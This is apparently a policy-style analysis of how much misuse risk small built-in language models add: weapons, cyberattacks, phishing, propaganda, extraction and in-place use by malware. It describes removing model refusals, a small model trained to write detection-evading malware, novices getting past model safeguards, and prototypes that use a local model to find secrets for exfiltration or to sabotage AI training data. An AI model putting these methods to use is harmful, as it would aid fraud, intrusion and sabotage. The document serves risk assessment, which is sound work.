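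Refusals have little effect on multiple-choice scores. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one of four larger open-weight models declined 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three declined none. The WMDP scores in the table should therefore also apply to copies that no longer refuse, unless removing the refusals damaged the model. The four larger models scored between 78% and 86% in biology, so Qwen-3-8B matched the weakest of them.

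Some small models hardly refuse even before anyone modifies them. Shanghai AI Lab also sent the models it tested openly harmful chemistry questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B declined only 4.4% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B declined 92.7%. Removing Qwen's refusals would therefore change little about how it answers such questions.

#### What happened when novices used larger models

These tests don't measure whether a model helps a person do anything. The best evidence on that is a randomised trial of much larger models, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet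 without AI.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials and work out the methods themselves. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

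The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and described this as "a modest performance benefit".

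The trial also shows why good test scores didn't lead to finished work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People in the AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from video.

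A second study found a much larger effect on work that doesn't require a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The sample was small (10 people without a scientific background, and 47 people with a scientific background who did the programming tasks), but an effect that large is hard to dismiss. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

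The two results are compatible, since a person can get a correct answer on paper and still fail in the laboratory. Neither is direct evidence about small models, and there seems to be no comparable trial of one. A small model is unlikely to do better in the laboratory than the leading models of 2025, which made damaging mistakes there and gave at most modest help. It might still explain basic concepts or summarise a textbook chapter, which would save a beginner some time.

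### Cyberattacks

In computer security, small models show the same gap between answering questions and doing the work. On CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 questions, the three small models that Shanghai AI Lab tested scored between 83% and 86%, not far behind the best model's 94.6%. On CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B solved none, Qwen-3-8B solved two, and the best model solved ten.

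Each model attempted each exercise once, with at most 30 messages, so a persistent attacker might get more out of a small model than these results suggest. An unlocked copy might also score higher, because a refusal would count as a failure and an unlocked copy wouldn't refuse. But the gain might be slight. In the experiment that Young cites, erasing the refusal direction barely raised a model's score on security tasks.

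Google's Gemma models do no better on this kind of knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B, which is slightly larger than the models considered here, scored 58% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Some of that score reflects ordinary computing knowledge. People who checked a sample of 128 questions judged 20 harmless, including one about how to compress files.

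A model that can't solve an exercise from start to finish could still help an attacker, for example by explaining an error message or writing part of a program for someone who already knows how the rest should work. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that it didn't test malware writing or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the best evidence that small models are capable comes from those two areas.

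#### A small model trained to write malware

Outflank sells attack tools that security teams use to test their own organisations' defences. In 2025 it published a model with 7 billion parameters that writes malware designed to avoid detection. According to Outflank's *Training Specialist Models*, slightly more than 8% of the model's programs worked and raised no alert in Microsoft's security software for businesses. Much larger general models did worse, including DeepSeek R1, which is about 100 times the size.

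The developer, Kyle Avery, writes that small open models "just don't cut it for technical work today" because they lack the necessary knowledge or reasoning. He thought that developers train small models in as many skills as large ones, and that a small model trained for a single skill could do better.

Avery started with an open-weight model that was already good at programming and first trained it on worked examples, most of them ordinary programming problems. He then trained it by trial and error, using a system he had built to automatically test and score each program the model wrote, and reinforced whatever scored well. He says that he wrote none of the example malware himself, and that someone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product.

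The work was harder than that last claim suggests. Avery does this for a living, and he had to decide what counted as success, automate the tests and stop the model from earning points with harmless programs. Windows Central reports that he spent about three months on the project and between $1,500 and $1,600 on training. The training took 69 hours on eight data-centre processors, or just under $3 per processor per hour. By comparison, training an adapter for Phi Silica takes about an hour on one processor.

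A model with an 8% success rate can still be useful to an attacker, because each attempt costs a fraction of a cent and Outflank found that allowing several attempts at the same task greatly improved the results. The attacker would still need to know which attempts had worked before using one on a real target. The expertise needed to build the model also matters less because Outflank put the finished weights online, though not the training code.

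The result covers only one stage of an attack. The model doesn't choose a victim or find a way in, and Outflank tested it against the same product it was trained to evade. Still, the result shows that a model small enough for a laptop can outperform far larger ones at a harmful technical task. Nobody seems to have shown the same with a built-in model. That would be a less promising starting point, because it is smaller and its vendor designed it for jobs like summarising text.

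### Fraud, harassment and propaganda

Size matters much less for persuasive writing. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages about US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, so a small model that can do this should be nearly as persuasive.

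The same was only partly true of conversations, which change people's minds more than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain, in chats averaging nine minutes. Among models with the same conversational training, those originally trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.8 percentage points more.

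Llama-3.1-8B moved opinions by about 6 points. The researchers then had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect to about 9 points, at least as much as GPT-4o achieved. Llama-3.1-405B is about 50 times the size of the 8B model and used about 50 times as much computing in training, which by the figure above should add about 3 points, roughly as much as choosing among replies did.

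But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the result is weaker evidence of what someone could do with an extracted copy alone. They would have to build a smaller substitute, which might choose less well, or make do with the 6 points.

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Replies full of factual claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were true.

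#### A test of Gemini Nano

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested the version of Gemini Nano built into Chrome at the end of June 2025, alongside three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters. He gave each model eight political personas to play, such as an aggressive and sarcastic supporter of the far right, and had it reply in character to 180 Reddit discussions. He wanted replies of about 300 characters, a length that suits a small model.

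The judge, also a language model, scored how well each reply fitted the character's tone, style and politics. The choice of character affected the results more than the choice of model, which suggests that Nano performed reasonably well compared with models several times its size. When the models answered a counter-argument, they stuck more closely to their assigned ideology and produced more extreme content.

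Olejnik showed that one person with ordinary consumer hardware can produce political comments in a consistent voice and check them automatically. He did not measure whether the comments persuade anyone, and he used no human judges. The judge was a model from the same family as one of the models it scored.

#### Phishing

Writing phishing messages also requires little knowledge from the model, because the attacker supplies the facts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gave five models details about particular people and had each write 105 messages. Gemma-7B succeeded 60% of the time by the paper's own measure, the lowest rate among the open models, and took about 1.9 seconds per message.

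Targeted phishing emails can get far more clicks than ordinary scam emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 12% of recipients clicked a link in ordinary scam emails, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for fully automated AI emails. The study was designed to test leading models, so a small one might not do as well, but it could fall well short of 54% and still get more clicks than the ordinary scam emails.

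Gemma-7B's lower success rate may not matter much to a fraudster, who can send thousands of imperfect messages and needs only a few replies. Someone asking a model for help with a dangerous chemical needs one correct answer. At 1.9 seconds per message, one machine could write about 45,000 messages a day. If 60% were usable, that would leave 27,000. A phone would be slower, but even at a hundredth of that rate it would write more than a person could.

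Running a model locally saves little money, because paid services are already cheap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the price of a message from a commercial model at $0.002 to $0.004, or $20 to $40 for 10,000 messages. *Tailored Truths* (2025) measured a cost of about $0.0045 for a 15-minute debate in which a model tried to change a person's mind. For comparison, it cites reports that workers at Russian troll farms earn about $660 a month for writing 100 comments a day. Replacing people with a commercial model therefore already brings almost all the saving.

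Privacy is the better reason to run a model locally. Olejnik points out that a covert operation can't safely depend on someone else's servers, and a local copy with its refusals removed won't start refusing halfway through a campaign.

The same qualities would help someone harass a particular person. None of these experiments measured harassment, but it seems to require an even less capable model, since the messages can be short and don't have to convince anybody. The sarcastic and condescending characters in Olejnik's study show that small models can keep up a hostile tone.

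These crimes require more than writing, though. A fraudster still needs addresses, a way to collect the money, and messages that get past filters. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Olejnik suggests that propaganda accounts run by a model may be detectable because they are too consistent.

### What limits small models

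A small model has less room to store facts, so it retains less of what it is trained on. Meta trained the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge exam, Shanghai AI Lab reports a score of 48.0% for the smaller model and 73.8% for the larger one. On the chemistry part of WMDP, they scored 53.2% and 69.4%.

Long tasks are harder still, because mistakes add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82% of such tasks. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 90% only 12%. In real tasks, a model can recover if it notices a mistake and corrects it, but that also takes skill. On GAIA, which tests assistants on tasks that take several steps, the three small models scored between 5% and 13%, and the best model scored 61%.

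Some small models partly make up for their size by reasoning in writing before they answer. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-3-8B's score on ProtocolQA rose from 29.6% to 52.8%, above the 405-billion-parameter Llama's 45.4%. The reasoning can run to many thousands of tokens, and Shanghai AI Lab set no limit on it. Phi Silica is limited to a few thousand tokens, so it would have no room for this. A long attack or a scam that lasts for weeks would also exceed that limit, unless other software kept notes and supplied them when needed.

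A longer context window isn't enough by itself. Llama-3.1-8B can take in 128,000 tokens, dozens of times as many as Phi Silica, and it still failed every CyBench exercise.

Small models also don't reliably stop when they don't know the answer, and may invent one that sounds as confident as a correct answer. Experts can often spot the problem, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. A weak model is therefore most likely to mislead novices, who would gain the most from a capable one. Removing refusals makes this slightly worse, because the model will also attempt questions that it would once have declined and can't answer.

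An invented answer matters more the longer it takes the user to find out. A program that doesn't work usually fails within seconds, and the user can ask the model to try again. In a laboratory, an invented answer can waste weeks of work or injure the user.

### Whether search or special training can make up for size

Web search helps with one disadvantage of small models, their limited recall, because a small model can extract facts from a document even if it couldn't have remembered them.

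The results so far suggest that internet access isn't enough for small models to do difficult work. In the CyBench exercises, Shanghai AI Lab gave the models unrestricted internet access and let them install any software, but the small models still solved two exercises at most. Even with the information available, they had to decide what to look for, judge what they found and carry out a long series of steps.

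Searching the web also loses some of the privacy that makes a local model attractive, because the search engine sees the queries. A person willing to search can do so without a model. In the laboratory trial, the group with only the internet did about as well on the core tasks as the group that also had some of the best models available.

There is better evidence for narrow training, because Outflank's model beat much larger ones. But training in the right general area isn't enough. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) tested several models built for scientific work, and Darwin1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, had one of the two lowest scores on WMDP.

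According to Outflank, malware was a good subject because computers can test many programs at once, automatically, and the result is fairly clear, so the model could learn from a large number of attempts. Persuasion is a harder subject because somebody has to find out whether people changed their minds. The 2025 persuasion study needed tens of thousands of conversations to train a model that could predict this.

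Training a model to help with biology is harder still, because experiments are slow. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth to find out whether their method for growing them had worked. Nobody can run thousands of such experiments in 69 hours to train a model. A developer could train the model on written questions instead, but that would mostly improve its scores on the kind of test where small models already outscore experts.

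## Whether an extracted copy adds anything to openly published models

On the marginal-risk view, a small model's abilities matter only if the attacker couldn't get the same help elsewhere. An attacker interested in Gemini Nano 4 almost certainly could, because Google publishes the models it builds Nano 4 from. Phi Silica is also closely related to a published model, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-3.5-mini. Apple's 3-billion-parameter models have no close published equivalent, but no public evidence shows that they beat open-weight models of similar size. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is harder to judge. Apple used Google's private Gemini models to help train it, yet in an early outside test it did worse at maths than the open-weight models it was compared with.

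### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. For example, a fraudster might email someone at a particular company to trick them into giving up a password.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The fraudster works alone and doesn't want a hosting company to see what he is doing, so he will use only models that run on his own laptop.
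2. Establish how much risk exists without the new model. Fraudsters stole passwords by email long before language models existed, and this one could write the messages himself.
3. Establish what defences exist. The company filters its email, and the filter treats a message the same way whoever or whatever wrote it.
4. Estimate how much risk the new model adds, given the existing risk and defences.
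5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, for example by improving the filter.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step is a subtraction. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the fraudster uses | Invented chance of getting a password |
|---|---|
| No language model | 20% |
| The built-in model, behind the vendor's filter | 24% |
| The best free model that runs on his laptop | 30% |
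| The extracted model, with its refusals removed | 31% |

The extracted model's marginal risk is 31% minus 30%, or 1 percentage point. The difference is 11 points when compared with using no model at all, but the fraudster could have 10 of those without extracting anything. It is 7 points when compared with the built-in model behind its filter. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with a more restricted release, and this one measures the filter's effect on someone who has no other model. The fraudster has another model, so the filter doesn't limit him.

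If the extracted model gave him only a 28% chance, its marginal risk would be zero, not minus 2 points, because he would use the free model instead. The extracted model must also be compared with the best free model available to him, because comparing it with a weaker one would overstate the risk it adds.

A difference of 1 percentage point can still matter if many people use the copy. For example, 1,000 such fraudsters would steal 310 passwords instead of 300. If the company and others like it improved their filters enough to halve every chance in the table, the difference would shrink to half a point, or five passwords.

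Researchers would need about 33,000 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. In practice, people have to rely on test scores and on what vendors say about how they made their models. This evidence can reveal a large gap between two models, but not a gap of 1 point.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known risks. It also doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, but this matters less for extracted copies, since a copy that is no more capable than a free model has few benefits of its own.

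### How close Gemini Nano is to Gemma

Google has described the relationship between Gemma and Gemini more specifically with each generation. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma*, says that Gemma uses the same technology as Gemini, which could mean little more than shared methods. When Google previewed Gemma 3n in May 2025, it said that the next generation of Gemini Nano would have the same architecture. Two models can have the same architecture and completely different weights, much as two spreadsheets can contain the same formulas and different numbers.

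Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, called the Gemma 4 models the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, and another Google post calls Gemma 4 its "base model". A base model is usually the set of weights from which further training starts, so Nano 4 probably began as a copy of Gemma 4's weights, which Google then changed to some extent.

Google says it optimised Nano 4 for "performance and quality" on Android, and it has not said that the model is identical to Gemma 4. Nano 4 is up to four times as fast as the previous Nano and uses up to 60% less battery. Neither improvement changes what the model can help an attacker do. Better answers might change that, but no scores comparing Nano 4 with Gemma 4 seem to be public.

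For most purposes, Gemma 4 is a better starting point than an extracted copy of Nano 4, even if the two models differ. Gemma 4 comes in formats that ordinary software can run and train, and people have already removed its refusals. Someone who extracted Nano 4 would get weights prepared for a phone's processor, and might face the same conversion problems that stopped the hobbyists in 2024.

The evidence is weaker for other versions. 9to5Google identifies the previous generation, on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26, as "nano-v3". Google's statement about Gemma 3n probably refers to that version, but it covers only the architecture. Google's statements about Nano 4 are about Android, so they don't show which Gemma model, if any, the current Chrome version comes from.

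However, an old model can be redundant even if no openly published model is nearly identical to it. An attacker choosing a model in late 2026 could use Gemma 4, which is almost two years newer than the copy people took from Chrome in 2024. The copy would add risk only if it were better than Gemma 4 at something harmful.

### Phi Silica and Apple's 3-billion-parameter models

Microsoft announced Phi Silica in May 2024 and gave its size as 3.3 billion parameters. That December, Microsoft's Windows blog said the company had based it on a derivative of the open-weight Phi-3.5-mini. Anyone can therefore download a close relative of Phi Silica, although it isn't clear how much the two differ. An attacker can also use any other open-weight model that runs on his computer, including some much larger than any model a vendor would build into its products.

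Vendors keep built-in models small because they share the device's memory with the owner's other programs, but an attacker can close those programs and run a larger model. Google's *Gemma 4 12B* explains how to run a model with 12 billion parameters on an ordinary desktop or laptop. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, and Copilot+ PCs have at least 16 gigabytes of memory. An extracted copy of Phi Silica would add something only if it did better than a model like this at some harmful task. It could if Microsoft trained it especially well for a particular kind of writing, but nobody has shown that it does.

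The best evidence on Apple's 2025 model is still Apple's own tests. The model did slightly better than Qwen-2.5-3B and came close to Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. The latter two have about a third more parameters, so Apple's model performed well for its size, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who can download the larger ones. The tests covered everyday requests, and two models that handle those equally well could still differ in how well they perform a harmful task.

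Those comparisons are out of date because in 2026 Apple replaced the model with AFM 3 Core and Google replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4. Apple compared its new model only with its own previous one, and no one seems to have published a comparison between AFM 3 Core and Gemma 4. Apple's model could have moved ahead if it improved more than the open-weight models did. For an extracted copy to add anything, though, it would have to beat Gemma 4 12B as well as open-weight models of its own size.

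Some free models also need less work than an extracted one. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, refuses so few harmful chemistry questions that an attacker could often skip removing its refusals.

### Apple's 20-billion-parameter model

Of the built-in models, AFM 3 Core Advanced is the most likely to offer something that open-weight models don't. It has no closely related open-weight model, it is several times larger than the other built-in models, and Apple trained it with help from a much larger private model. If that training gave it knowledge or skills that no open-weight model has, an extracted copy would make them available to anyone.

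#### What Apple took from Gemini

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The developer sends the larger model many prompts and uses its answers as training examples. A developer with enough access can also train the smaller model on the probability that the larger one gave to each possible next token, which carries more information than the answer alone.

The best evidence that Apple did this comes from Amar Subramanya, its vice-president for AI. He told journalists after Apple's keynote in June 2026 that the company had trained both on-device models and two of its server models on proprietary data, then "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reported his remarks and described Google's contribution as "distillation-based". *Large-Model AI for Apple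 Devices* later attributed that phrase to Subramanya. AppleInsider also wrote in its coverage of the event that Apple had polished the models by distillation from Gemini.

Apple can train a model on Gemini's answers without putting Gemini on anyone's phone. Subramanya's account of how Apple trained its models is therefore compatible with a statement by Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, that seems to contradict it. Federighi told journalists that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), but he was talking about which models Apple runs. Apple's technical post says only that it built the models "in collaboration with Google". The Next Web found that some coverage described Apple's models as distilled from Gemini, while other coverage claimed that they contained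 no Google technology.

It is much less clear how much Gemini contributed. The word "refined" suggests that Apple used Gemini's outputs late in training, after its models had gained most of their abilities from other data. Apple hasn't named the Gemini models or said how many outputs it used.

Distillation seems unlikely to have given Apple's model unusual harmful abilities. A distilled model learns most about the subjects in its training prompts, and Apple had good reason to choose prompts about summarising and dictation rather than malware. Gemini also refuses many harmful requests, so training on its answers to them would mostly teach the smaller model to refuse. General skills are a more plausible concern, since a model that learns to reason better about ordinary problems may also reason better about harmful ones.

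However, Google also trained the open-weight Gemma 3 models by distillation, so people who download them already get some of the benefit of a larger teacher model. The objection holds only if Apple received something from Gemini that Google left out of its open models.

#### Outside tests

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) tested Apple's model and open-weight models that October on the same MacBook Pro, which had 48 gigabytes of memory. He measured how much memory and power Apple's model used, observed what it read from storage, and examined its answers. He didn't inspect its weights because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering.

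Apple's model came last of four on a set of 20 maths problems, but it used about a third as much energy as the best open-weight model. Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models together occupied 2.0 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open-weight model of the same class. Apple seems to have made a large model that needs unusually little energy and memory to run but is not unusually capable.

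With only twenty problems, each one changes the score by 5 percentage points. Apple also advises developers against using the model for maths, coding or logical reasoning. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the model writes, which is what a fraudster would care about. But Apple's advice suggests that the model is weak at technical work, where an attacker would benefit most from something better than the free models.

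An extracted copy would probably lose much of the efficiency as well. Simon found that the model's 20 billion parameters are stored in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about 2 bits each. Apple's software selects a new set of weights roughly every 32 tokens and runs them on the Neural Engine, a part of Apple's chips designed for AI work. Someone who reproduced that selection on another kind of computer might still end up with a model that was slower than the free ones and no better.

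Free models of similar size are available. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, within the range of 1 to 4 billion that Apple gives for its own model. The two models are unrelated, but an attacker doesn't need Apple's model if another is equally useful.

Simon also found one sign of Google's involvement. Apple's model splits text into tokens using a table of 262,144 entries, the same size as Gemma 3's. If the two tables are identical, Apple could more easily have trained its model on the probabilities that a Google model gave to each token. Identical tables wouldn't show that the models share any weights.

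No one has reported extracting AFM 3 Core Advanced, but it was only released to the public in autumn 2026. If someone publishes a copy, researchers could test directly whether it has harmful abilities that openly published models lack. Even without one, they could test the installed model on harmless tasks that require similar skills, as Simon did with maths.

### Better in one language or medium

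A model that is ordinary overall can still be the best available at one task. Core Advanced can produce speech as well as text, and Apple's graders gave its voices 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the company's existing system. The gap was larger on conversational text, at 4.24 compared with 3.82. A scam caller could use a more natural-sounding voice.

Gemma 4 12B wouldn't be a substitute for Apple's speech model, because it understands speech and video but answers in text. Apple's model should instead be compared with open-weight speech models, some of which can imitate a person from a short recording. Apple compared its voices only with its own older ones, and its scores measure how good the speech sounds, not whether the model can copy a particular person's voice. Criminals can already use free tools to impersonate someone's daughter on the phone. Apple's model might help those who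 just want a pleasant, believable voice, but nobody has measured how much.

A model that is no better than Gemma in English could still be better in Danish or Vietnamese, especially if its vendor paid for good training data in a language that other developers neglected. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Core Advanced supports 25 languages. Apple tested AFM 3 Core in four groups of languages, but again only against its predecessor.

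Whether an extracted model helps a fraudster who writes to people in Denmark therefore depends on how its Danish compares with that of open models. He could instead write in English and translate with another free model, which would work reasonably well for a single email but less well for a long conversation, where small mistakes might make the victim suspicious. If an extracted model does add risk, it may well be in cases like this, where vendors' published average scores would not show it.

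### Whether the answer will last

An extracted copy stays the same while open-weight models keep improving, so any advantage it might have will probably shrink. Suppose an extracted model gave the fraudster a chance of success 3 percentage points higher than the best free model did, and free models closed the gap at a steady rate over six months. His average advantage over those months would be 1.5 points, and zero afterwards.

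Developers can't recall openly published models that people have already downloaded, so the level of ability Google released with Gemma 4, for example, will stay available. On the lasting-loss view, this is the main problem with releasing weights, but it also limits how much a model extracted later can add.

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. This suggests that open-weight developers could catch up quickly if new built-in models moved ahead each year. Built-in models are far less capable than the closed models in that comparison, so they should be much easier to match. An attacker who wants to work privately on a laptop also needs someone to produce a model with similar abilities that is small enough to run on it.

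Progress on fitting larger models onto phones may be fast too. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the start-up PrismML had compressed Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 enough to run on an iPhone 17 Pro. The model has 27 billion parameters and can use all of them at once, whereas Core Advanced uses at most 4 billion. At 4 bits each, 27 billion weights would fill 13.5 gigabytes, more than the phone's 12 gigabytes of memory, so PrismML must have used fewer bits. It is unclear how much quality the model lost or whether the compressed version is public.

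The same compression technique could make built-in models more capable. Apple has met with PrismML about using it to run larger models on iPhones. Since better compression helps both built-in and openly published models, whether an extracted model would have an advantage still depends on how good the models were before compression.

The marginal-risk view would be harder to defend if companies stopped publishing good small models. Google and Alibaba made most of the free models in these comparisons. If both stopped publishing, their existing models would remain available, but new built-in models would gradually become better than them.

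Google currently releases the open model before the Gemini Nano model based on it. It published Gemma 4 in April 2026, months before the first phones with Nano 4 went on sale, so nobody could have gained much by extracting Nano 4. This will remain true as long as Google bases Nano on models it has already published. Apple has no such practice, and if it keeps training on the outputs of Google's best private models, evaluators will have to compare each new Apple model with the open models available at the time.

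## Using the built-in model in place, without extracting it

Anyone who only wants answers from a built-in model can call it where the vendor installed it. Some people do this openly, to get free and private text processing on their own computers. Malware could do it too, as a researcher demonstrated with Gemini Nano in Chrome in November 2026, but criminals do not seem to be using the technique yet.

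### Wrappers for ordinary users

Apple offers its on-device model to apps, but a Mac has no built-in command for sending it a prompt. The free tool apfel adds one. It calls the model through Apple's Foundation Models framework and can run as a chat, a command that other programs can use, or a small server on the user's own Mac. The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so software written for OpenAI's models can use Apple's instead.

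The tool doesn't make the model more capable. Users get whichever model Apple installed, and they must have Apple Intelligence switched on. On the 2025 version of macOS, the model can handle 4,096 tokens at a time. On the 2026 version, according to apfel's documentation, Macs with an M3 chip or newer and at least 12 gigabytes of memory run Apple's larger model, which can handle 8,192 tokens.

The blog post *Testing Apple's On-Device LLM* (2026) confirmed that the tool made no network calls, but found it "painfully slow for anything complex", with answers taking 7 to 30 seconds. A user recommended the tool in *Apfel*, a privacy forum post, but called Apple's model "extremely limited" and thought an open-weight model would be better in almost every way.

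Most of Apple's technical limits still apply. The model keeps its refusals, and Apple's filters should still screen requests because they are built into the operating system. But Apple has less control over what people use the model for, because they get apfel from its developer instead of the App Store, where Apple can reject apps. They can also connect apfel to any program they like.

Chrome's model can be reused in a similar way. In 2024, hobbyists who wanted to run Gemini Nano outside the browser started with software that passed requests to the copy inside it. Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, controlled the model from outside the browser using only scripting software that comes with the operating system. A program that relies on Chrome's copy is subject to Google's decisions about it, since Chrome can replace the model with a new version or remove it when the computer runs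 low on resources.

Chrome places fewer limits on callers than Android, where each app has a quota and only the app in the foreground may use the model. According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, any website with an encrypted connection can run Chrome's installed model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. Chrome checks for user activity once, before it downloads the model, but Lucas found this check easy to satisfy with a simulated click or to bypass. A website that calls the model doesn't gain access to the visitor's files, but it could use visitors' computers for AI work it would otherwise pay for.

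### Why malware would call an installed model

The argument for using an installed model in place is that malware then needs no outside server and no large download. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), written for the security company Intezer, describes drawbacks to all the alternatives. Commercial providers look for abuse and close accounts, and paying them leaves a trail. Free services often ask only for a throwaway email address, but they limit the number of requests.

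Attackers can also look for API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a provider. Fishbein's team found 647 keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that scans for malware, but about 99.5% of them no longer worked.

Using an installed model requires no account that a provider could close and produces no network traffic that defenders could notice. The model also comes from a vendor that security software already trusts. However, attackers who can tolerate some network traffic have better options. Many people accidentally leave servers that run open-weight models exposed to the internet, and Fishbein cites a survey that found more than 175,000 such machines running one popular program. Using one of these servers costs the attacker nothing, and its model may be far more capable than a built-in one. A built-in model is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants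 to avoid suspicious connections or whose target is offline.

### Four demonstrations

Three malware prototypes from 2025 used openly published language models to do part of their work. Lucas's demonstration is the only one known to have used a vendor's built-in model.

According to Clark, Dreadnode's prototype tried to turn limited access to a Windows PC into administrator access. The model had to find a badly configured service running with administrator rights and use it to create a harmless text file as proof. The developer used Phi-3-mini, an open-weight relative of Phi Silica. The prototype succeeded, though it needed a lot of help, and Clark gives no success rate. The developer called such malware "fairly straightforward to implement".

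Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge built prototype malware to sabotage the training of another AI model by secretly deleting files from its training data. It used a small Gemma 3 model, whose size they give as 4 billion parameters in one place and 6 billion in another. Gemma wrote the code that found the files, deleted them and kept the malware running after a restart. The researchers call this a preliminary proof of concept and give no success rate.

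PromptLock is a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The security company ESET (2025) found samples on VirusTotal and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). NYU Tandon says ESET learned two days later that the samples came from the university's research.

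*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model could run a whole ransomware attack without a person directing it. A program of about 10 megabytes gave the model one task at a time. The model surveyed the machine, picked out valuable files, wrote code to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and composed a ransom note that referred to what it had found. The paper reports that open-weight models could write working components and complete the attack on several kinds of machine. It leaves out how the malware gets onto a computer, evades security software and spreads.

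The PromptLock samples that ESET found used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Accounts differ on where the model ran. Fishbein says it ran on the infected machine, but ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that the malware doesn't download the model, and that an attacker can connect the victim's network to a server running it. Raz and colleagues allowed for either possibility but assumed that the victim's machine had an internet connection. Because of this uncertainty, and because few victims would already have a model as large as gpt-oss-20b, PromptLock is weaker evidence for the use-in-place view than the other two prototypes.

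Lucas tested the copy of Gemini Nano that Chrome installs. He measured how well it could recognise login details on a computer, find personal information in emails, classify images and call other software. He then combined these abilities in a simulated operation that required no action from the computer's user. The model read a password from a webcam image, the password opened an encrypted archive, and the model sorted through the contents. The operation ended with a private key (a secret file that can give access to other systems) ready to be sent out.

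This fills the largest gap in the earlier evidence, but it doesn't show how often the same operation would succeed on real victims' varied and untidy computers.

Small models solve very few hacking exercises, but Lucas mostly used Gemini Nano for reading and sorting, which is close to what Google built it to do. An intruder may have thousands of emails and documents to go through before copying anything. A model that can pick out the few worth stealing saves time, and defenders are less likely to notice a handful of files being sent out than all of them.

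### What limits these attacks

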